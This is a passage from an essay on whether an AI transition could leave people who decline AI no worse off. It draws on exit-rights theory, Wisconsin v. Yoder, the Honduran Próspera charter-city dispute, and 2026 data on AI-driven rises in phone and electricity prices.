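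Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young, and grow up believing that they should obey. A man with savings and a trade can leave if the elders treat him badly, and if Hirschman is right, they will listen to him for that reason. His wife can't credibly threaten to leave, so a right they both hold may increase only his influence over the group. Okin still held that the right to leave must override any right of the group, and that people must realistically be able to use it.

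Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, distinguishes three obstacles. A community may forbid what someone wants to do, punish her for doing it, or have shaped her so thoroughly that leaving would mean becoming someone else. He illustrates the third with Sawitri Saharso's research on abused wives in Hindu communities in the Netherlands. They had the same legal right to divorce as other Dutch women, but many had grown up believing that a wife's standing depends on her marriage, and their parents would have felt disgraced if they had come home.

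Kukathas would say such a woman is still free, because freedom depends on whether people may act on their preferences, not on how they formed them. That view can't work for the argument about AI, which uses people's choices as evidence that they are no worse off. If a woman stays because she cannot conceive of herself as divorced, her staying is weak evidence that her life is going well. But no policy could remove Fagan's third obstacle entirely, since any upbringing makes some lives hard to imagine. This obstacle is a reason to be cautious about what staying proves, but it doesn't by itself justify breaking up the community.

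In a passage that Ben-Porath quotes, Kukathas says the most important condition for a substantive freedom to leave is a wider society that is open to people who leave. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, adds that the debate has neglected the state's own part in making women and girls inside minority groups vulnerable. Immigration law can do this by making a woman's residence permit depend on her marriage, which makes it harder for her to leave her husband. An authority that protected exit from communities of stayers could make the same mistake, for instance by tying a person's income or medical care to the community where she was born.

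### Which costs a community may impose

Leaving a group always means losing something. Ben-Porath cites the political theorist Jacob Levy's remark that a culture people could leave without losing anything would hardly be a culture. Brian Barry, in *Culture and Equality* (2001), therefore asks which costs a group may impose. Intrinsic costs are part of leaving itself, as when an excommunicated Catholic loses the sacraments. Associative costs come from other people using their own freedom, as when her old friends stop inviting her to dinner. External costs are ones the group has no right to impose, as when an employer who belongs to the church sacks her. The state can't remove the intrinsic costs and shouldn't forbid the associative ones, but it should prevent the external ones or compensate for them.

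With AI, the same test would apply to people leaving in either direction. If a woman in a village of stayers gets a brain implant, her neighbours are free to refuse to see her, but not to seize her house. If she later wants to give up her enhanced life, the company that made the implant is free to stop sending her improvements, but not to switch off a part she needs to walk.

Shared property is harder to classify. The Hutterites, a Christian group who live in farming colonies, own nothing individually, so someone who leaves at 40 has no savings after decades of work. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), Canada's Supreme Court refused to give expelled Hutterites a share of their colony's assets. The political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev has proposed that colonies set aside a few thousand dollars for each member who leaves. Ben-Porath thinks the public should pay instead, because the colony has already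 lost a member, while the wider society gains one and is the one that values free movement.

She calls such help an "entrance path", and argues that governments should put more effort into receiving people who leave and less into reforming the groups they left. Her examples include community colleges that recruit former members, clinics like those for immigrants, and laws such as Utah's that let some homeless teenagers act as legal adults. Without such a law, a 17-year-old boy who has left a sect may be unable to take a job or see a doctor, because no guardian can sign for him.

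Her argument about who should pay is even stronger for AI. Communities of joiners would probably be far richer than communities of stayers, and a stayer who moved to a joiner community would leave behind a village that could hardly manage with fewer people. If the village had to finance the move, it would lose money as well as a neighbour.

### Four conditions

These disputes suggest four conditions for a usable right to leave. A person has to know that an alternative exists, or she won't think of using the right. She needs the means to reach it, which the wives Okin describes and the Hutterites lack. Some community has to admit her, as Kukathas agrees. And she should be able to come back, because she can't be sure in advance how a new life will suit her.

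The option to return also helps people who never use it. Suppose joining is worth 10 to someone it suits and −10 to someone it doesn't, and a man thinks there is a 60% chance it won't suit him. If he could not return, joining would be worth −2 to him on average, so he would stay where he is. If he could return without losing anything, joining would be worth 4 on average, and he would try it.

| Condition | A stayer who wants to join | A joiner who wants to go back |
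|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Her community may have hidden the alternative | She remembers her old life |
| Means | She needs money and perhaps schooling | She may need a treatment that reverses the enhancement |
| Admission | Joiners may have no use for her work | Her old neighbours may not want an enhanced person among them |
| Option to return | Depends on what joining does to her | She can probably join again |

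The last two conditions conflict with other people's freedom. If every community may choose its members, as Kukathas believes, they may all refuse the same person. Forcing each village to take back everyone who left would give the villagers neighbours they had not chosen. Keeping at least one ordinary town open to anyone, like the capital in Alexander's archipelago, would be less intrusive. A returning joiner would then be sure of an ordinary life, though perhaps not among the people she missed.

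### The Amish and the last years of school

The Amish are the closest existing case of a community that limits technology and lets its members leave. Their best-known legal dispute began in 1968, when three fathers in Wisconsin, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, stopped sending their children, aged 14 and 15, to school after the eighth grade. The state required attendance until 16, and a local court fined each father $5. The fathers accepted the teaching of reading, writing and arithmetic, but objected that high school taught competition and worldly success, and took teenagers away from their community at the age when they should be learning its work.

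In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court sided with the Amish fathers on grounds of religious freedom. It found that one or two more years of school would do little to prepare a child for modern life, while compulsory attendance could destroy the Amish way of life. The judges were not persuaded that children who later left would be helpless, since the Amish teach them practical skills and habits of hard work.

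Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the Court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and left out the children's. Only one of the children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she objected to high school on religious grounds. Douglas agreed with the ruling in her father's case but would have asked the other two what they wanted. He warned that a child who never goes to high school may lose access to "the new and amazing world of diversity that we have today". The majority replied that the case didn't depend on the children's wishes because Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, which may be good law but leaves open what the other two children wanted.

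The Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies at Elizabethtown College estimates that about 85% of children raised Amish join the church as adults. About one in seven doesn't, which suggests that leaving is possible in practice. Amish teenagers see their non-Amish neighbours every day, and many spend a few years sampling other ways of life before deciding whether to be baptised. Someone who leaves before baptism doesn't normally face formal shunning, and the church will take back even a baptised member who repents.

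On three of the four conditions, then, the Amish do fairly well. They do worst on means, because a person with eight years of school is shut out of most well-paid work. Ben-Porath suggests that Wisconsin could have granted the exemption and also set up an adult education fund for Amish people and anyone else who had left school early and later struggled to find work. This seems better than either side's position in the case, because it would have left the parents alone and still given the two children who did not testify a second chance.

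We can't tell from the 85% figure how many would stay if leaving were easier. The sociologist Charles Hurst and the anthropologist David McConnell found that in Holmes County, Ohio, stricter Amish groups keep more of their children than more permissive ones. Perhaps a demanding life inspires more commitment, or perhaps strict groups make their children less able to leave.

Amish children also give up much less by staying than the children of stayers might. An Amish farmer lives about as long as his neighbours and can use the same hospitals. If joiners lived for 1,400 years, a girl who stayed because nobody had properly explained the alternative would lose almost all the years she could have lived.

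### Homeschooling in the year 3000

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris worries that AI could make this kind of ignorance permanent. He imagines Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000 who still teach that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old. Parents today can filter what their children read, but this is exhausting, some outside ideas get through, and the children eventually leave home. With AI, parents could have a tutor that teaches advanced mathematics without ever mentioning evolution, a library of gripping novels that share the family's values, and software that reads every message their children receive.

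Isolation would also become less of a financial disadvantage. Children from closed communities now tend to earn less because they lack the right qualifications and contacts, but lower earnings would hardly matter if nobody needed a job. And if people stopped ageing, the elders who made the rules in 2025 could still be enforcing them a thousand years later.

Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful. They argue that people can avoid unwelcome moral truths for long only if doing so doesn't put them at a competitive disadvantage. A prophet who retreats to the desert keeps his beliefs pure but may die there, and one who preaches to others risks changing his own mind. The argument fits most of history well, but it depends on isolation being a disadvantage. Shlegeris's families have an income and machines that deal with the outside world for them, so they could stay isolated indefinitely.

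The parents have a better case than it may seem. By then the outside world could be full of media that superintelligent systems have designed to capture attention and change people's values. A mother who kept her son away from it might be protecting his judgement, since a boy who abandons his faith because a machine manipulated him hasn't reasoned his way out of it. William Galston, a political theorist whom Ben-Porath largely follows, opposes using schools to make children autonomous, because doing so can undermine people's ability to live by their deepest beliefs. Someone would also have to decide what children must hear, and a government with the power to correct every family's errors could use it to spread its own.

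On the other side, the children have not agreed to any of this, and raising them in isolation removes the first condition for a usable exit. Their isolation would also differ from that of the North Sentinelese, who were never part of the society that now leaves them alone. These children's parents know about the alternative and have chosen to hide it.

The baseline helps settle part of the dispute. In a future without transformative AI, a homeschooled girl would almost certainly meet people who disagreed with her parents, and she could leave at 18. A perfect filter would take that away, so it would leave a child already alive at the transition worse off than in the baseline in an important respect. A promise that her family can carry on as before therefore doesn't include a right to perfect filters. Her parents could answer that the outside world would be far more persuasive than before,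 and that a stronger filter only restores the old balance. That justifies blocking manipulation, but not hiding the fact that other people live differently and would take her in.

Children born centuries later cannot make even this complaint under the Pareto test, because they would not have existed without the transition (the non-identity problem). Anyone who wants to protect them needs a separate principle about what parents owe their children.

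Ben-Porath avoids most fights over parents' rights by directing her policies at adults and older teenagers. She can do so because today's closed communities don't completely shut out the outside world. She describes a boy called Franky, who stopped believing in Jeffs's teachings in his late teens and went to look for another life in a nearby town. If a filter had blocked all outside information, he might not have known the town existed. In a world with advanced AI, her approach would therefore also need to guarantee that everyone hears about the alternatives from someone outside the family by the time they grow up. Alexander's visiting teacher goes further by speaking to children throughout their upbringing. A single honest conversation at 18 would intrude less, but it may come too late for someone who has spent every day of her life with a tutor that trained her not to believe it.

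Shlegeris expects many people to want such tutors. He thinks that if an AI told devout parents their faith was mistaken, they would give up the AI rather than the faith, and a competitor would sell them a more agreeable AI. Some of his critics expect that people would welcome the truth if they reflected carefully. Even if these critics are right, a filter can prevent that reflection from starting.

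### When joining can't be undone

A right to leave also has to work for people who join the transformed society, and some enhancements would make it nearly useless to them. A woman may be free to return to village life but have no body to live in because she destroyed it when she uploaded her mind, or she may have raised her intelligence so far that village life bores her.

She may also stop wanting to leave. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire. All the vampires she meets are delighted with their new lives, but becoming a vampire changes what people care about, so their delight doesn't tell her whether she should become one by her present values. Reports from people who are happy they joined the enhanced world would have the same weakness. Fagan's third obstacle would also apply in reverse once she had joined,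 because leaving would then mean becoming someone else.

Forbidding every irreversible choice would be too strict. Having a child is irreversible and changes what parents care about, and hardly anyone thinks that makes the choice unfree. But developers could offer enhancements in stages, starting with reversible ones, with a waiting period before the final step. The wait would be a small burden for someone who expected to live for centuries, though someone dying of cancer couldn't wait as long.

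### When declining means death

Suppose Maya, the stayer who wants nothing to do with AI, has a cancer that only joiners can cure. She moves to their region and is treated. Did she choose freely?

Nozick would say yes. In his view, other people make a choice involuntary only if they narrow someone's options by doing something they had no right to do, and nobody gave Maya cancer. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti disagrees. She holds that a choice isn't voluntary if someone makes it only because every alternative is unacceptable. Fagan quotes Onora O'Neill's similar view that consent doesn't make an arrangement legitimate when it merely reflects a lack of opportunity to do anything else.

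Olsaretti's account fits the case better, but Maya can lack a free choice without being worse off. If she would have died of the same cancer in a future without transformative AI, she is as well off as she would have been even if she refuses the cure. If ordinary medicine would have found a cure in time, and AI's arrival ended that research, refusing leaves her worse off and premise 3 fails. In either case, her decision to join shows that she prefers the new life to dying, but not that she prefers it to the life she had. We could therefore learn little about how many people wanted the new world by counting those who joined for medical reasons.

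Much depends on whether the cure requires her to join. If it works only through a brain implant, death is what Barry calls an intrinsic cost of refusing implants. If it is a pill that the joiners could post to her village but withhold to attract residents, they are using her illness to make her move. Requiring communities to sell life-saving medicine separately from membership, where possible, would remove most of these forced choices. Some stayers would still refuse the pill because of how it was made, as adults are entitled to do.

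They aren't entitled to do it for their children. American courts regularly order blood transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith forbids them, but let adult Witnesses refuse. On the same principle, if Maya's eight-year-old daughter Elsa had leukaemia, a court should order the cure even if it came from AI. Treatment for ageing could wait until she was old enough to decide, because she would lose almost nothing in the meantime.

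Waiting doesn't always keep both options open. Suppose a brain implant works only if the patient receives it before the age of ten, while the brain is still developing, and can never be removed. Elsa can have either the abilities her father Daniel wants for her or the ordinary life her mother Maya wants to protect, but not both. An eight-year-old can say which she would like, and Douglas was right that someone should ask, but she can't understand what she would be giving up either way. Someone else has to choose for her, and a right to leave won't let her reverse that choice later.

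## What charter cities show about opting into different rules

The charter city, a new city with its own laws inside an existing country, is the closest anyone has come to building something like Alexander's archipelago. The economist Paul Romer proposed the idea in 2009. He thought many countries stay poor because of bad rules, such as price controls that give power companies no reason to connect new customers. Reforming a whole country is hard because some people gain from the old rules, so Romer suggested trying new rules in a place where nobody lives yet.

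In Romer's plan for charter cities, a host country sets aside enough empty land for a large city and adopts a charter containing the city's basic rules. Anyone who likes the charter may move there. A third country acts as guarantor, for instance by supplying judges, so that settlers and investors don't have to trust the host government. Romer's model was Hong Kong under British administration. He suggested that Canada could help run a similar city at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba.

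Supporters thought such a city would harm no one. The land is empty, so nobody loses a home or a way of life. Settlers and investors come because they expect to gain, and they can leave if they are wrong. The host country earns money from land that produced little before, and everyone else in the country keeps the same laws. If this is true, a charter city is a Pareto improvement. Critics objected mainly to the guarantor, which reminded them of a colonial power, and to the possibility that residents would have no vote. Romer answered that moving to the city is a way of voting for it.

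His first potential host was Madagascar, but its president fell from power in 2009, partly because of public anger over a plan to lease farmland to a South Korean company. Honduras went further toward hosting a charter city.

### How Honduras came to have a private city

The Honduran Congress amended the constitution in 2011 to allow "special development regions" with their own laws. The country was still in crisis after a 2009 coup, and President Porfirio Lobo's government hoped the regions would bring jobs. Many Hondurans thought the government was giving away national territory. A critical history of the zones, Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), describes more than 50 legal challenges and a formal accusation of treason against Lobo, the president of Congress and 126 of its members.

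Lobo had asked Romer to lead a commission to keep the process honest. In September 2012 the government signed an agreement with private investors without showing it to the commission, and Romer and his colleagues withdrew. The commission turned out to have no legal standing, because the government had never published the decree that created it. No foreign country had agreed to be a full guarantor either, so the two main safeguards in Romer's plan were missing before anyone had built anything.

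A month later the Supreme Court struck down the law for violating national sovereignty and the constitutional form of government. In December, Congress removed four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber. All four had opposed the regions. Tercera Información calls this a coup against the court. Congress said it removed the judges for ruling against a law for purging the police, so it is hard to know how much their opposition to the regions mattered.

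Within weeks, Congress amended the constitution again to allow "zones for employment and economic development" (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials). A detailed law followed in September 2013. Each zone could have its own taxes, courts, police and regulations. A committee appointed by the Honduran government replaced Romer's foreign guarantor. The Supreme Court, with new judges, upheld the law in 2014.

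Erick Brimen, a Venezuelan-born American, and Gabriel Delgado, a Guatemalan, founded the company Honduras Próspera in 2017. Their zone, Próspera, opened on the Caribbean island of Roatán in 2020, backed by venture capital funds associated with Peter Thiel and Sam Altman. The company planned to make money by developing land and charging residents for "governance-as-a-service". Romer wanted an outside government to guarantee a city's rules, but in Próspera a company drafts many of the rules and also profits from the city.

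Most figures on Próspera's achievements come from the company, Honduras Próspera, which published them while seeking compensation from Honduras. In its *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), its main written submission in that case, the company says it has raised more than $166 million and created thousands of jobs. It also expected $5 billion of investment over ten years at a port on the mainland. By law, Hondurans had to make up 90% of the zone's workforce. Some of those workers might otherwise have worked in Roatán's hotels, so the zone's job count may overstate the gain to the island.

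The population is harder to determine because Próspera also registers "e-residents", who can run a business under its laws without living there. Press reports in 2024 gave totals of up to about 2,000, most of them e-residents.

### The village next door

The zone's first site on Roatán was mostly empty, but it lay beside Crawfish Rock, a village of a few hundred people, most of them English-speaking Black islanders. Nobody there had to move or live under the zone's rules, but many villagers opposed the zone once they learned what a ZEDE was. Some said the company had described the project to them as a tourist development.

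The villagers most feared losing their land. The 2013 law let the Honduran state expropriate land for the zones if it paid compensation, and the villagers doubted they would get a fair price. The company promised not to take land this way, and the state expropriated no land in Crawfish Rock before Congress repealed the law. But the power to expropriate belonged to the state, and the company's later owners might want more land than its founders did.

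A threat can make people worse off even if nobody carries it out. Suppose a villager's house is worth $40,000 to her, and she thinks there is a 5% chance the state will force her to sell it for $20,000. The zone already gives her an expected loss of $1,000, and she has less reason to repair the roof. By the standard of premise 1, she is worse off unless the zone also brings her something worth at least as much.

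Honduras Próspera believes it does. It says that 40% of the village depends on the zone and that the company has provided running water, English classes, and transport for older children who would otherwise walk an hour and a half to school. It quotes workers who are grateful for their jobs, but it chose those workers, and people who depend on an employer may hesitate to criticise it. The company, in turn, says that some of its supporters refused to testify for fear of retaliation. The zone's first chief official resigned after someone tried to kill him.

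Some people in Crawfish Rock never wanted the zone to open, but if the company's 40% is roughly right, others would lose if it closed. Honduras can no longer satisfy both groups without compensation. A rule that allows only Pareto improvements would have blocked the zone in 2020 if it hurt even one villager, but it would now block closing the zone because that would hurt the villagers who work there.

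The villagers had no vote on whether the zone should exist, because the law required a local vote only in more densely populated areas. The zone's residents hardly needed a vote, since they had all agreed to its rules by moving there. Anyone who sets up a community with different rules can get its members' consent this way, no matter how many neighbours object. In the household with Maya and Daniel, individual opt-in lets Daniel decide whether to join a community of AI users, but it gives no say to the people who live beside the planned site.

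### Repeal and the claim for billions

Opposition spread far beyond Roatán, and Tercera Información counts the zones among the central issues of the 2021 and 2025 election campaigns. Honduras Próspera denies that the opposition was ever popular, citing a 2022 poll in which only 3% of the new president's voters named the zones as a main reason for their vote. The poll is weak evidence, because voters can dislike the zones and still care more about wages or crime.

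The new president, Xiomara Castro, had promised to abolish the zones. In April 2022 Congress unanimously repealed the 2013 law, with votes from the party that had created it. It also began to remove the zones from the constitution but never finished.

Honduras had tried to make such a repeal very difficult. The 2013 law promised investors that their rights would last at least ten years after any repeal. A treaty with Kuwait then guaranteed the system to Kuwaiti investors for 50 years. Another clause of the 2013 law automatically gave everyone operating in a zone any better treatment that Honduras had granted in a trade agreement, so Honduras Próspera argues that the 50-year guarantee applied to every investor in the zones. The company also signed its own stability agreement with the government in 2021. Honduran presidents serve four-year terms, so a 50-year guarantee would bind about a dozen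 governments.

These promises did not stop Congress from repealing the law, but they gave the company grounds to demand payment. The company did not challenge the repeal in Honduran courts, as Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* explains. Instead, in December 2022, it took Honduras to arbitration at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body, claiming almost $10.8 billion, or about $1,000 for every person in Honduras. A Honduran quoted in Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation* feared that paying it would "break a state". The villagers of Crawfish Rock, who had no say in the zone's creation, would be among those paying.

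Honduras took steps to leave ICSID in February 2024, according to Reuters' *Honduras moves to exit World Bank arbitration body* (2024), but the case continued. That September the Supreme Court ruled that the whole legal basis for the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. The company accuses Castro's government of packing the court, though Congress had chosen the judges in a deal among the three largest parties. Opponents of the zones are just as suspicious of the 2014 ruling in the zones' favor, which came after Congress had removed four judges.

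### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

Nasry Asfura, a conservative from the party that created the zones, became president in January 2026. His government quickly moved to rejoin ICSID, and El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) gives 16 August as the return date. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) describes opponents who think the system favours foreign capital over the rights of communities. Asfura's election did not bring back the zones, which "remain legally void" according to Cruz's *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026).

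Próspera continues to operate despite the ruling. In September it swore in its own "civil prosecutor". Lopez (2026) reported in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal* that the attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, had at first considered talks with the company. Aspra instead filed a criminal complaint against the new prosecutor and another man for treason and usurping public functions, according to Quintero (2026) in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*. Próspera then proposed talks. Flores (2026), an opponent of the zones, argues in *Próspera* that the company's ability to keep operating confirms that the law punishes only the weak.

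The company has also reduced its claim to $1.63 billion, about $150 for every Honduran. Mealey's' *Island City Investors Want Honduras To 'See Reason' Or Pay $1.63 Billion* (2026) reports the new amount and quotes the company as preferring "a constructive dialogue". Honduras argues that Próspera was never lawfully established and that the case affects its essential security. It asked the tribunal to settle such objections first, but the tribunal refused in March, in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), because the objections were too closely tied to the rest of the case. Aspra expected the tribunal's members to inspect the investments on Roatán and the mainland in October, so a final decision may not come soon.

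The new claim is about ten times the $166 million the company said it had raised, mostly because of the choice of baseline. Honduras Próspera compares its position with a future in which Honduras never repealed the law and the business grew as planned. If the baseline were the situation before the investors arrived, returning what they spent would be enough.

Each side also has a good argument about the repeal itself. The developers relied on promises that Honduras had made at every level of its law, and investors would have little reason to trust a country that can cancel such promises without compensation. The government replies that a company may not act like a sovereign state on Honduran soil, and that voters must be able to change their laws. The Congress that wrote the 2013 rules had just removed four judges. Its leader, Juan Orlando Hernández, later became president, went to prison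 in the United States for drug trafficking and received a pardon. If his promises bind Hondurans until the 2060s, people who were children in 2013, or not yet born, will have lived most of their lives under a decision they could not affect. Repaying investors what they spent, with interest, seems a fair compromise, but it would not give them the certainty that Romer wanted a guarantor to provide.

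### Shenzhen and the record of other zones

Supporters of charter cities often point to Shenzhen, which borders Hong Kong and became a special economic zone in 1980. Foreign companies could invest there on terms that were illegal elsewhere in China, and employers could pay market wages. About 300,000 people lived in the surrounding county in 1980, many of them farmers and fishermen. By 2020 the city had more than 17 million residents.

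China's national government created the Shenzhen zone, appointed its officials, and could have closed it at any time. The zone had no foreign guarantor and nothing like Honduras's 50-year promise. Investors came because the same party was likely to stay in power and wanted the experiment to succeed. When the new rules worked, the government extended many of them to other cities. So a zone can attract investment without legal guarantees if its host has lasting reasons to support it. Honduras offered much stronger legal guarantees, but its successive governments took opposite positions on the zones.

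The table compares the three cases.

| | Romer's proposal | Próspera | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| People already there | Nobody | A village next door | Farming and fishing villages inside the zone |
| Who makes the rules | The host, in a charter | A company, with approval from a government committee | The national government and its officials |
| Who stands behind the rules | A foreign government | Treaties and arbitrators | The ruling party |
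| Who can move in | Anyone who accepts the charter | People who accept the zone's terms and pay its fees | At first, Chinese citizens with a permit |

Shenzhen's villagers did not choose the special economic zone. They lost their farmland to the city, although many built apartment blocks on the plots they kept and grew rich from the rent. Migrants chose to come and could work there, but most never received the household registration that gave full access to local schools and housing.

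Shenzhen is a poor guide to how special economic zones usually perform, because people remember it better than the zones that failed. The economist Jin Wang compared Chinese cities that got zones early with cities that got them later. She estimated in 2013 that a zone raised local wages by about 8% and living costs by about 5%. The average worker gained, but someone on a fixed pension would have been worse off.

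Results elsewhere have been less impressive. In 2019, Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong used satellite images of night-time lights to estimate growth in 346 zones in 22 emerging economies. Many zones grew no faster than the country around them, and those that started fast often slowed down. A related study by Frick and Rodríguez-Pose found that zones also helped nearby areas, but the benefit shrank with distance and disappeared beyond about 50 kilometres. Satellite images give a rough measure of economic activity, but they don't show whether the villagers or the factory's owners receive the income.

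Growth inside a zone can also be misleading because people and companies choose whether to enter. In a district where ten people earn $20,000 a year and 90 earn $5,000, the average income is $6,500. If the ten high earners move into a zone, the average inside is $20,000 and the average outside falls to $5,000, although nobody's income has changed. A community that had joined the AI economy could look successful for the same reason if its first members were already rich, young and healthy. Luis, who is 74, could then learn little from its results about how joining would turn out for him.

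Americans may get a version of these zones. During his 2023 campaign, Donald Trump proposed building up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. By 2025, a group that included people connected to Próspera was lobbying for legislation to exempt such cities from some federal regulations, such as those on new medicines and nuclear power. As of late 2026, freedom cities remain a proposal. Much of the empty federal land is dry, so a city there could take water from ranchers and Native American tribes far outside its borders. Congress generally can't stop a later Congress from changing the law, so residents would depend on continued political support, much as Próspera did.

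### When the zone is stronger than its host

All these zones depended on a host stronger than they were. Honduras had the police and the courts, and could declare Próspera void without the company's consent. The company's main protection came from treaties and foreign arbitrators. Shenzhen depended even more on its host, since Beijing could replace its officials.

Communities of joiners might begin in a similar position. The first town to reorganise itself around advanced AI would be inside an ordinary country whose voters could tax it, regulate it or shut it down. If AI made the joiners thousands of times richer and gave them better weapons and advisers than any government, the host country could no longer enforce those measures or a repeal of the joiners' privileges. A tribunal could order the joiners to pay compensation, but perhaps nobody could make them pay.

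Stayers would then be in a position more like that of Crawfish Rock than that of Honduras. They would live beside a much richer community that they had not invited, and might depend on it for work and running water. Their position would be weaker than the villagers' in one respect, because Próspera needed local workers, while a community with advanced AI might need none. The villagers could also appeal to a national government stronger than the company, and that government eventually took their side. Próspera's investors feared that a later Honduran government would break its promises to them, and stayers would have the same fear about later generations of joiners. Stayers therefore have reason to settle terms early, while ordinary governments can still refuse the joiners something they want.

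## Effects on people who stay: lost skills, prices and competition

Joiners can affect stayers without ever touching their land, bodies or laws. They can do so directly, by polluting a river or releasing something dangerous. They can do so through prices, by buying so much land, electricity or computer memory that everyone pays more for it, or by selling goods so cheaply that a stayer's business fails. They can also leave, taking their skills, taxes and companionship with them. A rule of non-interference can forbid the pollution, but it can hardly forbid people to buy, sell or move away. So premise 3 could fail even if everyone obeyed the rule.

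### Why economists treat prices differently from pollution

Economists call an effect on people who didn't agree to it an externality. They usually count technical externalities, such as pollution, as market failures, but not pecuniary ones, such as price changes.

Suppose a power plant saves $50 by not filtering its smoke, and the smoke does $80 of damage to a villager's crops. Together they are $30 poorer, so something is wasted. Now suppose data centres outbid phone makers for memory chips, and Maya pays $50 more for her next phone. She loses $50 and the chipmaker gains $50, so nothing is wasted. If she doesn't buy the phone, the chips go to someone willing to pay more for them. The high price also gives chipmakers a reason to build factories.

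The distinction also has a practical purpose. If people had to compensate everyone whose prices they affected, a family that bid for a house would owe money to all the other bidders, and a good baker would owe the bad one across the street. The distinction has exceptions. The economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that price changes can also cause waste when people lack information or can't insure themselves against risks.

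None of this helps meet the strict Pareto test, because the chipmaker's $50 doesn't cancel Maya's loss unless the chipmaker gives it to her. Someone who believes the AI transition can be a Pareto improvement could answer that Maya never had a right to cheap memory. That is probably true, but it changes the claim from nobody being worse off to nobody being wronged.

Price changes can also help stayers, so a fair test would look at everything a person buys. But stayers are badly placed because they pay more when joiners want more of the things both groups need, such as land and power, and they have decided not to use many of the goods that AI makes cheaper.

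### Phones, electricity and water in 2026

People who don't use AI already bear some of these costs. In a December forecast described in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026), the research firm IDC says that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects the average phone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682, about $227 more than in 2025. It also expects PC prices to rise by 15.7% in 2027. It expects no relief until the second half of 2028, because new memory capacity will probably go to AI and servers first.

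The rise in the average price overstates how much more people pay for the same phone, because the average also rises when cheap phones disappear. IDC expects the major brands to raise prices by 10% to 30%. It also expects sales of phones priced below $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Another research firm, Omdia, warned that the memory in a phone selling for under $100 could cost its maker about $70 in the third quarter of 2026, up from $14 a year earlier, according to TechNews' *AI 帶動記憶體成本狂飆，百美元平價手機恐面臨絕版危機* (2026). A farmer who has never used a chatbot might therefore be unable to replace a broken phone.

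The dispute about electricity is sharpest in the area served by PJM, the grid operator for 66 million people in the eastern United States. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand is highest, and customers cover the cost. Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, reports that the market's independent monitor attributes to data centres $6.3 billion of the latest auction's cost and nearly half of the $63.6 billion from the last four. Half of that total would be roughly $480 per resident, although businesses, including the data centres, pay part of it. These auctions are only part of the cost of power, and data centres accounted for 9% of all wholesale costs in the first part of 2026, while the total rose by 46% to $56.7 billion (Howland, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far*, 2026).

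One defense of the industry is that the market's rules are at fault. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, accept that bills in the area have risen by about 20%, but blame the design of the auctions and the way PJM models supply and demand. They estimate that errors in PJM's model will cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own energy model, so it has an interest in finding fault with PJM's. Households that pay more are worse off whether the cause is rising demand or bad rules, and it could be both, because bad rules can turn a rise in demand into a much larger rise in price.

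PJM, the grid operator, told federal regulators that its plan for a further auction would succeed only if states protected ordinary customers from the costs (Howland, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, 2026). In November, consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centres from its demand forecast, because they thought going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026).

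Water use is a more local problem. Many data centres evaporate water to cool their machines, and in 2021 Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the water in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon. The city released that figure only after a legal fight with a newspaper. Google had agreed to pay for an expansion of the city's water system. If that left residents with as much water as before at the same price, it compensated them directly.

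Most of these losses are small enough to compensate. A person who replaces a phone every three years would need about $76 a year to cover the whole rise in the average price. But nobody has offered phone buyers compensation, and it is hard to see whom they could ask for it, because thousands of companies contribute to the shortage and none has broken a rule.

### When joiners sell more cheaply

AI can also hurt stayers by making goods cheaper. Suppose a carpenter in a village of stayers makes 50 tables a year. Each costs him $400 to make and sells for $1,000, so he earns $30,000. Then a factory run by AI starts selling equally good tables for $500. If he matches that price, he earns $5,000.

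The village could ban the factory's tables, but that would protect only the carpenter's sales to his neighbours. If ten of his customers live in the village and 40 live elsewhere, he still earns only $10,000. The ban doesn't make the neighbours worse off than before, because they still pay $1,000. Someone would still have to pay the carpenter $20,000 a year to restore his income, and he might not want to make a living from tables that are no longer worth what he charges.

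A village that sold nothing to outsiders would avoid this problem, but it would also have no money for medicine, tools or phones.

### Taxing people who leave

Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether brain drain, the emigration of skilled people, harms the countries they leave. In 1972, the Indian-born economist Jagdish Bhagwati proposed a tax under which professionals who moved from a poor country to a rich one would pay 15% of their income to the country they had left, with no time limit. He later changed this to 10% for ten years. *Skilled Migration* (Dumitru, 2012) explains that Bhagwati was trying to reconcile the right to leave with concern for the poor.

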